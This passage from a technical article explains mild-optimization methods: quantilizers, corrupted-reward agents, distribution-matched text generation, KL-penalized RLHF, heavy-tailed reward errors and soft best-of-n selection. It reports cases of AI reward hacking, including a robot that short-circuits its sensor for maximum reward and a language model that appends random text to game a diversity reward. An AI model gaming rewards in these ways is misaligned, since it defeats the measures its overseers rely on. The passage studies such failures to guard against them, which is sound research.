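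The quantilizers beat the maximizers on true score in all three games, but simply imitating people worked somewhat better than quantilization in Mountain Car and Video Pinball. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better than the imitator, while those with larger q did about as well as the imitator. Carey nevertheless states in the abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks.

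The pattern also doesn't match the theory, under which quantilizers should have done best on Video Pinball. It is the only one of the three where hidden value has an upper limit, since trapping the ball can only lower the true score.

Carey notes that the agents saw only a sample of human play and that their networks copied it imperfectly. A small q makes both problems worse because it discards most of the data. The best 1% of the recordings is about four games for pinball and 38 for Hopper. *Quantile Filtered Imitation Learning* (2021) shows the effect in a simple one-step task, where agents copied only the actions with the highest estimated values. Across 50 runs, stricter filters reduced systematic error but made the results vary more, and the best filter depended on the amount of data.

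### Corrupted rewards

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues studied an agent whose reward is wrong in some states. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum reward.

They prove that without assumptions about which rewards can be wrong, no agent can do well in general. The robot might suspect that the shower's reward is false, but the reward for baking cakes could just as well be the false one. They assume that at most m of N states have a false reward, and that the agent can reach every state and stay there. They also assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that good states are common, with at least half the states having a true reward of 1/2 or more, at least a tenth having 0.9 or more, and so on.

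Their agent visits every state, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ and stays there. This is a quantilizer whose base distribution gives every state the same probability. At least (1 − δ)N states are truly worth δ or more, and at most m states are false, so the average true reward is at least

δ × (1 − m/((1 − δ)N)).

The best threshold is δ = 1 − √(m/N). The agent's regret, meaning how much true reward it loses per step compared with an agent that knows everything, is then at most

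1 − (1 − √(m/N))².

If 0.1% of the states are false, the threshold is about 0.97 and the regret is at most 0.06. Under the same assumptions, an ordinary reward maximizer can have regret close to 1.

Other ways of adding randomness don't give this protection. Suppose one action leads to an honest state worth almost 1, while 99 actions lead to a false state that shows a reward of 1 but is worth 0. An agent that occasionally takes a random action nearly always ends up in the false state. A quantilizer that picks between the two states goes to the honest one half the time, but one that picks among the 100 actions does no better than the agent that occasionally acts at random. The protection comes from spreading the base distribution over states rather than actions.

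Everitt and colleagues tried this in a grid of 25 tiles. One tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, one to four goal tiles were honestly worth 0.9, and empty tiles were worth 0.1. The "soft-max" version of Q-learning favours better actions without always taking the best. The average true rewards over 100 runs were:

| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
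| Soft-max Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Even choice among goal and false tiles | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

The last row shows the theoretical prediction, which is the same for all three thresholds because each admits the goal tiles and the false tile but not the empty ones. With two or four goal tiles, the agents came close to this prediction. With one goal tile, the stricter agents fell far short of it, probably because of how the program learned rather than the rule itself. Individual runs varied widely because an agent that picks the false tile stays on it.

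In most tasks an agent can't collect reward by staying in one place. Everitt and colleagues therefore give a more general version that picks among whole policies and requires those policies to get their rewards from different states. Otherwise the agent might pick at random among many ways of reaching the same shower. But the guarantee is often much weaker, and the agent has to evaluate every possible policy first, so they describe this version as unsuitable for practical use.

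### Choosing q

Demski and Garrabrant describe how to choose q. If the designer knows that the average overstatement under the base distribution is at most c, and can tolerate an average of r, then q should be c/r. In the 1,000-action example c is 1.1, so a designer who can tolerate 2.5 should use q = 0.44. The designer doesn't need to know which action is the exploit.

However, the designer has to estimate c, and rare exploits are easy to miss. Someone who checks 100 actions drawn from the base distribution has a 90% chance of missing the exploit, and someone who checks 1,000 still has a 37% chance. If they miss it, the average overstatement appears to be zero, which suggests that any q is safe. Demski and Garrabrant worry that lowering q will seem to improve performance until it fails, possibly suddenly. In the example, the average score rises at every step as q falls from 1 to 0.001, while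 the true value peaks early and then collapses.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies the same problem for a family of selection methods that includes drawing several outputs and keeping the best one. As selection gets stronger, true reward can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. When it rises and then falls, there is a single peak, which the paper calls the hacking threshold. A designer who can reliably measure true reward at several strengths, at least on a sample, can therefore search for the peak efficiently.

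Research on learning from fixed datasets uses probability ratios, much like 1/q, to calculate how much errors measured on the data can grow under a new policy. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) applies a similar factor to language models, but lets the designer choose the distribution on which to measure the errors. Checking more of the outputs that training will favour could reveal an exploit too rare to appear in ordinary samples.

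### Harm that builds up over time

A small increase in the probability of each action can produce an enormous increase in the probability of a sequence. Suppose a trader sells a large block of shares on one day in ten. A single sale is harmless, but ten in a row would crash the market. The trader's chance of doing this in a given ten-day period is 1 in 10 billion.

Now suppose that selling has the best score each day. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that chooses afresh every morning sells every day, because selling makes up exactly the top tenth of its base distribution. It is only ten times as likely as the trader to sell on any given day, but the crash is now certain. The guarantee fails because the harm comes from the combination of sales. If the harm of each sale added up separately, the total would still be at most ten times that of the trader.

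The agent can avoid this by ranking whole ten-day plans and picking from the best tenth of those. The chance of ten sales in a row is then at most 1 in a billion. But the agent sells on fewer than three days on average instead of ten, so it gives up most of the extra score. It also needs a base distribution over whole plans, and almost every plan for a long task is one that no person has carried out.

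### Where the trusted actions come from

The guarantee compares the quantilizer with the base distribution, so it offers little protection if the base distribution is bad. For example, a base distribution copied from English hospital managers in the early 2000s would have included leaving patients in ambulances. If people cause some harm in 1% of their actions and those actions score well, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 can cause that harm in 10% of its actions. In Wahi's second case, a worthless output made up half of the base distribution. A quantilizer that ranks such an output first chooses it every time if q is 0.5 or less.

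A very cautious base distribution has the opposite problem. A quantilizer never takes an action with a base probability of zero, and if trusted behaviour produces a result only once in a million times, the quantilizer will also produce it rarely unless q is tiny. Producing it reliably would require a q of about one in a million, and the guarantee would then allow a million times as much hidden harm as trusted behaviour causes.

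Demski and Garrabrant ask where trusted distributions would come from. A language model trained on human writing is one candidate, but it imitates people's mistakes and may be wrong about how often people do rare things. *Quantilization*, a reference page on LessWrong, the forum where much of the discussion took place, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. A researcher at Forethought who works on risk-averse AI likewise considers how to train one an open problem. Drawing many actions and filtering them works for moderate values of q, but at q = 0.000001 the agent needs about a million draws to find one acceptable action.

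Demski and Garrabrant point out that a quantilizer also has no particular reason to build other quantilizers. If it writes a new program to do its job, it picks from the best-scoring tenth of the programs that a trusted programmer might write, and those may include maximizers. Even if every successor quantilized, the limit on how much more likely an action can become could weaken with each generation. If each used its predecessor's behaviour as its base distribution, with q = 0.1, an action could become 10 times as likely after one generation, 100 times after two and 1,000 times after three. In the 1,000-action example, the third generation would take the exploit every time.

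## A text generator told to balance its outputs

A quantilizer ranks actions one at a time, but some goals concern all of an agent's outputs together. If a language model writes thousands of short biographies, its designer might want half of them to be about women. No single biography can meet or miss that target, so the designer can look for a distribution of texts that has the right proportions and otherwise stays as close as possible to what the model already writes.

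### Why a reward for each text cannot ask for half

Suppose that every biography of a woman earns a reward of r and every biography of a man earns a reward of k. If a share w of the biographies are about women, the average reward is

wr + (1 − w)k.

This is a straight line in w. If r is larger than k, the best share is 100%, and if k is larger, it is 0%. If they are equal, every share earns the same reward, so no choice of r and k makes 50% better than every other share. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins et al., 2021) shows more generally that a fixed reward cannot express goals that are convex functions of how often an agent ends up in each situation. The squared miss, (w − 0.5)², is such a function. A fixed reward can produce a 50% share if the designer also penalizes the model for leaving its starting behaviour, because the penalty turns the line into a curve.

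In *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked four small language models for the gender of a worker in a given occupation. They then trained the models with direct preference optimization, a standard method that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Half of the preferred answers were men and half were women, but after training, every model gave the same gender every time for any one occupation. Stating the desired proportions in the prompt did not help either, and the average error rose slightly in all four models. *Sample What You Say* (2026) may suggest a reason. It cites evidence that instruction-tuned models collapse to one answer when asked for a random draw, even though they can describe the right distribution.

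### The closest distribution with the right averages

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, proposed a method that they call Generation with Distributional Control. It works as follows:

1. The designer chooses some features of a text and a target average for each. One feature might be 1 if a biography is about a woman and 0 otherwise, with a target of 0.5. Another might be 1 if the person is a scientist, with a target of 1, so that every text has to be about a scientist.
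2. Of all the distributions that meet the targets, the method selects the one with the smallest KL divergence from the base model.
3. It estimates the numbers that define this distribution from a sample of the base model's texts.
4. It trains a new model to match the distribution.

The second step has an exact solution. If any distribution meets the targets, exactly one of them is closest to the base model, and it has the form

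p(x) ∝ a(x) × exp(λ₁φ₁(x) + λ₂φ₂(x) + …).

Here a(x) is the probability of text x under the base model, φ₁, φ₂ and so on are features of x, and each λ sets how strongly the distribution favours its corresponding feature. This is a tilted distribution, meaning the base distribution reweighted by an exponential and rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. A target of 1 is a limiting case, in which λ grows without bound and the probability of texts without the feature falls to 0.

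To find λ, Khalifa and colleagues drew 20,000 texts from the base model and gave each a weight of exp(λφ). They then adjusted λ until each feature's weighted average was close to its target. If 7.4% of the texts are about women and the target is 50%, λ must be about 2.5, which gives each biography of a woman 12.5 times the weight of a biography of a man.

The formula gives the relative probability of two finished texts, but it can't generate new ones. A language model generates text one word at a time, so it must be trained to produce texts in the new proportions. In each round, the method draws texts from one model and trains another to make each text more likely, by an amount proportional to the text's weight under the formula divided by its probability under the first model. Whenever the trained model gets closer to p than the model supplying the texts, it replaces that model as the source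 of texts.

A designer could also skip the training, draw texts from the base model and discard most of those about men. This would give exactly the right proportions, but the model would have to generate about seven texts for every one kept.

### Biographies by GPT-2

Khalifa and colleagues started from the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that is tiny by current standards, and trained it further on 700,000 Wikipedia biographies. Only 7.4% of the biographies it then wrote were about women. Their main results were:

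| Targets set together | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 50% women | 7.4% | 36.7% |
| 40% artists | 10% | 31.6% |
| 40% scientists | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| 10% business and politics | 10.9% | 10.2% |
| 10% sports | 19.5% | 11.9% |
| 50% women | 7.4% | 28.8% |
| 100% scientists | 1.2% | 74.7% |

The first row comes from one experiment, the next four from a second, and the last two from a third. The shares moved in the right direction every time, but the model fell well short of the target when it had to produce much more of something rare.

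Part of the shortfall may come from the third step. Khalifa and colleagues stopped adjusting λ once the squared error was below 0.01, which allows a miss of 10 percentage points. For a target of 50%, the distribution the model learned to match might therefore have contained only about 40% women. This can't explain the result for scientists, who ended up 20 points below their target.

A separate test compared matching a distribution with maximizing it. The goal was text that a classifier would judge very positive. One model learned to match the reweighted distribution and wrote varied sentences. Another used the same formula as a reward to maximize, and all 10,000 of its outputs were the same sentence: "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!"

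Later work has come closer to the targets. *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints* (Smith, Diamant and Trippe, 2025) used Gemma-2-9B, which has about 80 times as many parameters as the earlier model. In the children's stories it wrote that began with a lawyer, the lawyer was a woman only 18% of the time, whereas 41% of American lawyers were women in 2024. The paper's more successful method minimizes the squared distance from the targets plus a small multiple of the KL divergence from the base model. It left less than a third as much imbalance as Khalifa and colleagues' method, but moved the model further from the base model.

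### How much more likely a text can become

For a feature that is either present or absent, the formula gives every text with the feature the same weight. If a share m of the base model's texts have the feature and the target is m*, then

- each text with the feature becomes m*/m times as likely, and
- each text without it becomes (1 − m*)/(1 − m) times as likely.

No probability ratio can exceed the larger of these two numbers. *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* (2025) applies the same idea to revising beliefs. It proves that a revision rule minimizes the KL divergence among all distributions that give an event a chosen probability.

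Raising women's share from 7.4% to 50% makes each biography of a woman 6.8 times as likely and each biography of a man 0.54 times as likely. If some texts do hidden harm, the average harm is at most 6.8 times that of the base model, by the same argument as for a quantilizer. A quantilizer is the special case where the feature is being among the best fraction q of outputs and every output must have it. Then m = q and m* = 1, so the average harm is at most 1/q times that of the base model.

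The limit weakens quickly when a designer combines targets. If 1.2% of biographies are about scientists, 7.4% are about women and the two are independent, fewer than one in 1,000 are about female scientists. If the designer required half of all texts to be about female scientists, each of those texts would become roughly 560 times as likely.

Equal weights also mean the method changes nothing within each group. If 1% of the women in the base model's biographies are scientists, 1% of the women in the balanced set will be too. Half of the biographies would be about women, but a stereotype about their professions would remain. A designer who wants balance within each profession has to set a target for each one. Smith and colleagues did this for eight professions and then checked six others. Four of those six became more balanced and two became less balanced.

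### Asking for an average score

The limit on probability ratios doesn't carry over to a feature that can take any value, such as a score. Applying the method to the earlier 1,000 actions, where ordinary scores stop at 10 and the one exploit scores 100, gives:

| Target | Chance of the exploit | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| None (base distribution) | 0.10% | 4.0 |
| Half of outputs score at least 8 | 0.25% | 4.0 |
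| All outputs score at least 8 | 0.50% | 4.0 |
| Average score of 8 | 2.85% | −23 |
| Average score of 8, counting scores above 10 as 10 | 0.48% | 3.2 |

If half of the outputs must score at least 8, the exploit becomes only about 2.5 times as likely, because it gets the same weight as any other output that scores 8 or more. The gain from better ordinary actions roughly equals the extra harm.

If the average score has to be 8, the exploit becomes more than 28 times as likely. The average score of the ordinary actions rises only from 5.0 to 5.3, and the exploit supplies almost all the rest of the increase. This happens because the method minimises KL divergence from the base distribution. Raising the average to 8 with ordinary actions alone would require a divergence of about 0.62, compared with 0.07 when the exploit is used. Keeping the divergence small, which is meant to protect against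 exploits, therefore makes this exploit more likely than it would be if the target were met with ordinary actions.

A lower-scoring exploit would do more damage, because the generator would need more copies of it to raise the average. If the exploit scored 20 instead of 100, it would take up 6.2% of outputs and the average true value would fall to about −55. If it scored 1,000, it would take up about 0.3% of outputs and the average true value would be about 2. Capping the scores at 10 before averaging removes most of the problem, but the designer has to know that outputs that don't use the exploit never score above 10.

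### Rewarding whatever is too rare

A reward can express a target share if it depends on the model's other outputs. Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026), in *MaD-RL*, a paper that Meta published in September 2026, draws a group of answers to each prompt, sorts them into categories and counts the share in each. An answer then earns more if its category is too rare and less if it is too common. The size of the reward depends on which measure of distance between distributions the training is meant to reduce. With a target share t and a current share c, the four versions are:

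| Distance | Reward | t = 20%, c = 5% | t = 20%, c = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | t − c | 0.15 | −0.20 |
| Forward KL | t/c − 1 | 3.00 | −0.50 |
| Reverse KL | log t − log c | 1.39 | −0.69 |
| Jensen–Shannon | ½ log((t + c)/2c) | 0.46 | −0.14 |

Forward and reverse KL measure the KL divergence between the target and the current shares in opposite directions. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares the target and the current shares with their average.

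The squared-error reward, target share minus current share, is the same error signal that a thermostat with proportional control uses. Like that thermostat, it settles off target when something keeps pushing the other way, in this case the reward for correct answers. Suppose that a model should write half of its programs in Python and half in Go, but its Python programs are correct 10 percentage points more often. Training settles only when programs in both languages receive the same total reward on average. That happens at 56% Python if correctness has 55% of the weight and balance has 45%, and at 95% Python if correctness has 90%. The choice of distance matters, because with the reverse-KL reward the figures are 53% and 71%. These calculations leave out other parts of the training, such as a penalty for leaving the starting model.

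Kulkarni and colleagues tested the rewards on Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba. In two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH, the model could write its solutions in English, Chinese, Spanish, Hindi or French. In CodeContests, a set of programming problems, it could use Python, C++, Java, Go or JavaScript. One target gave each language 20%. The other gave nothing to two languages (English and Chinese, or Python and C++) and a third to each of the other three.

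When correct answers were the only goal, the model drifted towards one language, which was Chinese on GSM8K, Spanish on MATH and Python on CodeContests. All four balancing rewards brought the mathematics solutions close to 20% per language. Their results differed more when the target was uneven. On CodeContests, the median Jensen–Shannon divergence from that target was 0.006 with reverse KL and 0.095 with squared error, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 0.69 (no overlap).

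Balance cost some accuracy:

| Problems | Correct, no balancing | Correct, with balancing |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.7% | 80.2–84.0% |
| MATH | 46.7% | 38.1–45.4% |
| CodeContests | 37.9% | 31.7–35.2% |

The ranges cover the median results for the four rewards and both targets. Some loss is expected, since the targets move programs out of the languages in which the model performs best. Kulkarni and colleagues could not separate this loss from changes in the model's performance within each language, because a model might use Hindi for the easier problems.

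### Satisfying the classifier

A program labels each text with a category, and that label is the proxy score. Khalifa and colleagues used the share of female pronouns in a biography to decide whether it was about a woman, and lists of words to identify professions. The science list included "student", and the sports list included "player", so a piano player would count as an athlete. Smith and colleagues mostly relied on the pronoun at the start of a story's second sentence, or on a title or first name in the first sentence. They describe this rule as good enough only for a proof of concept.

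Matching the closest distribution gives some protection against wrong labels. Every text with a given label gets the same weight, so the proportion of mislabelled texts among them stays the same as in the base model. This works well if the feature is common, but not if it is rare. Suppose that only 0.01% of the base model's texts really have a feature, and that the classifier also wrongly finds it in 1% of texts. If the target is 50%, about 99% of the outputs labelled as having the feature will be mislabelled, and only 0.5% of all outputs will really have it.

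A method that pushes a classifier's output as far as it will go has no such protection. *The Illusion of Control* (2026) examined one that generates restaurant reviews by working backwards from a classifier. A language model acting as judge found no fluent reviews among 20 outputs. Nine were repetitions or jumbled words, and 11 were on other subjects, such as city news. On average, the 20 outputs showed 0.8 of the three requested attributes, fewer than the 1.2 expected by chance. The paper also warns that the standard classifier tends to give garbled text a default label, so it can count that text as a success.

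Sometimes the label is right but the text lacks the intended quality. In Jiang and colleagues' method, the model first picks a hidden label, such as "woman", with the desired probability, and then writes an answer to go with it. For one-word answers, training brought the share of women to within about 5 to 10 percentage points of an even split. But when the models wrote whole stories about a worker's day, the gender balance of the characters hardly changed.

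### Filling the quota with poor texts

A balancing reward can also favor wrong answers. The MaD-RL experiments usually added the two rewards together, so a wrong solution in Hindi helped the balance as much as a correct one. Suppose one answer in a group of 16 is in Hindi, the target is 20%, and balance has 45% of the weight. With the forward-KL reward, the Hindi answer earns 0.99 even if it is wrong, while a correct answer in a language with three of the 16 answers, close to its target, earns only 0.58.

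Kulkarni and colleagues also tried giving the balancing reward only for correct answers, which removes this incentive. This version matched the even target slightly better in mathematics, but adding the rewards worked better for programming and for all the uneven targets.

Models have exploited a related reward for variety. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) describes a model that was rewarded both for getting the right final answer to a mathematics problem and for making each response different from its others. It learned to add random text after the right answer. The researchers tried counting variety only when a response was similar in meaning to the prompt, but the model switched to random text that was superficially on topic. The problem did not occur when a reward model judged the whole response. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile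 Reasoning* (2025) notes that variety is much easier to achieve than correctness on hard problems, so it caps the reward for variety and gives it only to correct solutions.

Image generators show the same kind of damage even without a separate reward for variety. Smith and colleagues asked a model of wild animals to produce six species in equal numbers. Foxes and wolves together rose from under 7% of the images to 33%. But about 8% of the images no longer showed any of the six species, and more images blended several animals.

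### Categories that the base model never produces

As with a quantilizer, a text that the base model never writes keeps a probability of zero. If the base model never writes biographies of female astronauts, no value of λ will produce any. Very rare categories may also be impossible to reweight, because the sample may contain no examples of them. A sample of 20,000 texts has an 82% chance of containing no example of something that occurs once in 100,000 texts.

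Training on a model's own outputs has the same difficulty. In simulations, Smith and colleagues' methods could raise a category from 0.1% of outputs to 80%. For rarer categories, the better method came close to the target if enough examples happened to turn up during training, and otherwise the model didn't change.

Kulkarni and colleagues' reward applies only to answers that the model gives. If a language has fallen to 2% of answers, 72% of groups of 16 answers will contain none in that language. When every answer in a group is in the same language, they all get the same balancing reward, and the training method ignores rewards that are equal across a group. Some runs lost a requested language almost entirely in this way.

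By default, Qwen3-4B wrote nearly all its mathematics solutions in English and its programs in Python. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore first trained it on correct examples in all five languages, then chose a version that used all five rather than the most accurate version. This makes every target reachable, but any limit on how much more likely a text can become is then relative to the retrained model, not the original.

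## A language model penalized for leaving its starting behaviour

The balancing methods start from a desired average and select the nearest distribution that reaches it. More commonly, developers train a language model to maximize a reward minus a penalty for moving away from its starting behaviour. They hope the penalty will keep the model producing texts for which the reward is reliable.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Developers then train the language model to raise its score from the reward model. Write a(x) for the probability of text x under the starting model, π(x) for its probability under the model in training, and r(x) for its score. Training maximizes

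average of r(x) − β × KL(π, a).

KL(π, a) is the average of ln(π(x)/a(x)) over the texts that the new model writes. A text that has become ten times as likely therefore loses 2.3β points, and β sets the strength of the penalty for leaving the starting behaviour.

Without the penalty, the best policy is to write the highest-scoring text every time. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that this would happen even with a perfect reward, because a perfect reward also has a highest-scoring text.

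### Why the penalty turns maximizing into matching

With the penalty, the best policy is a whole distribution. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, proved that maximizing the penalized reward is the same as matching the tilted distribution

p(x) = a(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of a(x) × exp(r(x)/β) over all texts.

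The proof starts from the penalized reward of a single text, r(x) − β ln(π(x)/a(x)). Since r(x) equals β ln exp(r(x)/β), the penalized reward can also be written as

−β ln[π(x) / (a(x) × exp(r(x)/β))].

By the definition of p, the denominator is Z × p(x). Substituting this and averaging over the texts that π produces gives

average penalized reward = β ln Z − β × KL(π, p).

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the second term is never negative, and it is zero only when π and p are the same distribution. The best policy is therefore p, and the objective is lower for every other policy by β times that policy's divergence from p.

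The balancing methods use the same family of distributions, with λ in place of 1/β. In those methods the designer chooses the average and calculates λ from it, while here the designer chooses β, which then determines the average. Korbak and colleagues remark that β has no clear meaning of its own.

For the earlier 1,000 actions, where the one exploit scores 100 and the others at most 10, the tilted distributions are:

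| β | Exploit | Average true value | Exploit, scores capped at 10 | Average true value, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.26% | 2.5 | 0.11% | 4.0 |
| 20 | 10% | −98 | 0.13% | 4.1 |
| 10 | 93% | −927 | 0.16% | 4.2 |
| 5 | over 99.9% | −1,000 | 0.23% | 4.2 |
| 2 | over 99.9% | −1,000 | 0.50% | 3.0 |

The starting distribution has an average true value of 4.0, and with uncapped scores every choice of β lowers it. At β = 10, the formula multiplies the exploit's weight by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the best ordinary action's weight by only 2.7. Counting every score above 10 as 10 cuts the exploit's share at that β from 93% to 0.16%. The average true value still never gets above about 4.3 for any β, because the exponential puts the most weight on the highest scores and the capped exploit still has one of them. A quantilizer reached 5.5 on the same actions.

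### A small divergence can hide a large change

A quantilizer limits how much more likely any single output can become, but a KL penalty does not, because the divergence is an average that rare outputs hardly affect.

Suppose that a model behaves as it did before 99% of the time and writes one particular text the other 1%. If the starting model wrote that text once in a billion times, it is now 10 million times as likely. The divergence is only

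0.01 × ln(0.01/0.000000001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99) ≈ 0.15 nats,

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. A quantilizer with the same divergence would keep the best 86% of outputs and make none of them more than 1.16 times as likely. With β = 10, the change costs 1.5 points of reward, so it pays if the text scores more than 150 points above the average.

### Light and heavy tails

Whether such texts exist depends on how fast high scores become rare. Suppose that a model makes scores above some level t more common, so that they occur with probability 1/t, and otherwise leaves the proportions alone. This roughly doubles the average score in both of the following cases, but the cost is very different:

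| Level t | New chance of a score above t | KL if the old chance was 1/t³ | KL if the old chance was e⁻ᵗ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.013 | 0.99 |

If the chance of a score above t is 1/t³, the scores have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than exponentially. The model can then get the same gain with almost no divergence by relying on ever rarer texts with ever higher scores. If the chance is e⁻ᵗ, the tail is light, and relying on rarer texts never reduces the divergence needed for that gain.

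Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved this in general in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the starting model's scores have a heavy tail, then for any average score, however high, and any limit on divergence from the starting model, however small, some policy reaches that score within that limit. If the true value has a light tail, so that only errors make the scores heavy-tailed, the true value of such policies ends up no higher than the starting model's, even as their scores rise without limit.

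The result is better when the tails are light. If the score is the true value plus an independent error, both have light tails, and the true value has no upper limit, then lowering β raises the average true value without limit. The exponential of a sum is a product, so the formula reweights the distributions of the value and the error separately. The distribution of true values is therefore the same as it would be if the score had no error.

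This result depends heavily on the errors being independent of the true values. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Answers whose true value lies between −1 and 1 have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other answers are scored exactly. The tails are light and the errors average zero at every true value, but almost every very high score belongs to a mediocre answer with a large positive error. However high a score the designer demands, the average true value of the answers that reach it stays below 1.

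The same problem can arise without a KL penalty, when an agent picks at random among outputs that score above a threshold. If the errors in the score are independent of the true value and have a sufficiently heavy tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true value back to where it started. The same would happen with a quantilizer as q shrinks.

The heavy-tail theorem shows that bad policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues expect that training with a fixed β will usually let both the reward and the divergence grow, so the true value may grow too. They are more worried about the common practice of adjusting β during training to hold the divergence near a setpoint. Once the average reward is large, a model trained this way may gain more reward by making its exploits more extreme than by writing better answers.

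### What two reward models look like

Kwa and colleagues examined the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) and, with the larger model, 16,000 texts written by a chatbot. The scores were mostly close to a normal distribution, which has a light tail, but the larger model's scores on random strings were ambiguous.

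Random sampling seldom reaches the extremes, so they also searched for strings that the larger model would score too highly. The best one they found was so improbable that using it for 1% of outputs would make the model diverge from its starting behaviour by 13.35 nats, while raising the average reward by less than 0.03. With the same divergence, a model could instead produce only the best 1 in 630,000 of its ordinary outputs, which would raise the average reward far more.

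This is reassuring about two small models, but the search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. Light-tailed scores are also hard to reconcile with earlier experiments, which found that true quality falls when a model trains too hard against a reward model. That should not happen if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are not independent, and that whatever produces a large error also tends to make the answer worse. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

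### Capping the score or changing the penalty

Capping each text's score rules out the worst case, because a bounded reward has no heavy tail. A text that would have scored a million then counts no more than one at the cap. If the designer caps only the average score, a model with heavy-tailed scores can still reach the cap by very occasionally writing enormously overrated texts. It can then improve on its objective only by reducing its divergence from the starting model, which can fall to almost nothing. Kwa and colleagues show that all nearly optimal policies in this case have about the same true value as the starting model.

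A cap can also distort an accurate score. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades shares. Financial returns have heavy tails, and an agent with clipped rewards would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one. They did not test capping, though they note that researchers who train agents on Atari games routinely clip rewards to between −1 and 1.

Another proposal replaces the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, which averages (π(x)/a(x) − 1)² over the starting model's texts. Squaring penalizes large ratios heavily. In the one-in-a-billion example, the KL divergence was 0.15, while the chi-squared divergence is about 100,000. Limiting the chi-squared divergence also limits hidden harm, because by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, average hidden harm can exceed the starting model's by at most the square root of the divergence times the standard deviation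 of the harm under the starting model.

A chi-squared penalty helps less against exploits that are only moderately rare. When the 1,000-action agent had to reach an average score of 8, minimizing the KL divergence led to the exploit 2.85% of the time and an average true value of −23. Minimizing the chi-squared divergence instead lowered the exploit rate to 1.7% and raised the average true value to −11, still far below the starting distribution's 4.0. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* lists chi-squared penalties among the published remedies for reward hacking but tests a different remedy.

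### Choosing less greedily among several drafts

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and use best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. This can't make any answer more than n times as likely, because an answer can be chosen only if it is among the n drawn. It still picks out overrated answers as n grows.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* tests soft best-of-n, which draws n answers and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). A large λ gives ordinary best-of-n, and λ = 0 picks an answer at random. The researchers took 60,000 answers to one prompt and reversed the relation between the score and the true reward for the top 5%. When n was about 50 or more, soft best-of-n with the best λ gave about 10% more true reward than always picking the top-scoring answer. In a second test, the researchers trained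 small reward models on preferences with 25% of the labels wrong. Soft best-of-n again kept the true reward near its peak, and where the score was misleading throughout, the best λ was 0. However, the developer again needs a sample of true rewards to find the best λ.

The same work introduces best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of answers and keeps the best. The gap between its output and a tilted distribution is at most 0.007 nats if the scores are first converted to percentile ranks. This conversion is a kind of cap, because an exploit that scores 100 then ranks barely above an ordinary answer that scores 10. Since ranks lie between 0 and 1, the tilted distribution makes any answer at most λ/(1 − e^(−λ)) times as likely as it was under the starting model, or about 10 times for λ = 10.

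Soft selection has had a harder test on a simulated robot arm. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, had a robot policy propose up to 75 short sequences of movements at a time, and a simulator predicted how well and how safely each would go. They then put errors into the simulator. Across 60 tasks the results were:

| Simulator error | Always the top score | Soft selection, best setting |
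|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% safe completion, 7.8% violations | 53.0%, 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8%, 9.5% | 52.2%, 7.2% |
| Noise in object positions | 44.5%, 9.8% | 45.8%, 8.2% |

Without selection, the robot finished 43.8% of episodes safely and broke a safety rule in 10.3%. The gains from soft selection are modest, and each completion rate has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way. Khattar and colleagues tried four degrees of softness, and none was best throughout. The table shows the best degree for each error, so it somewhat overstates the gains.

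In a further test with noisy positions, the selection rule rejected every movement that the simulator predicted to be unsafe. It still chose 95 unsafe movements with five candidates and 161 with 75 candidates. The larger search found more movements that the simulator wrongly predicted to be safe, and no rule that relies on the same predictions can remove them.

The penalty for unusual answers in *From Curiosity to Caution* does bring in a second source of information. With 512 drafts per question, the share of correct answers was:

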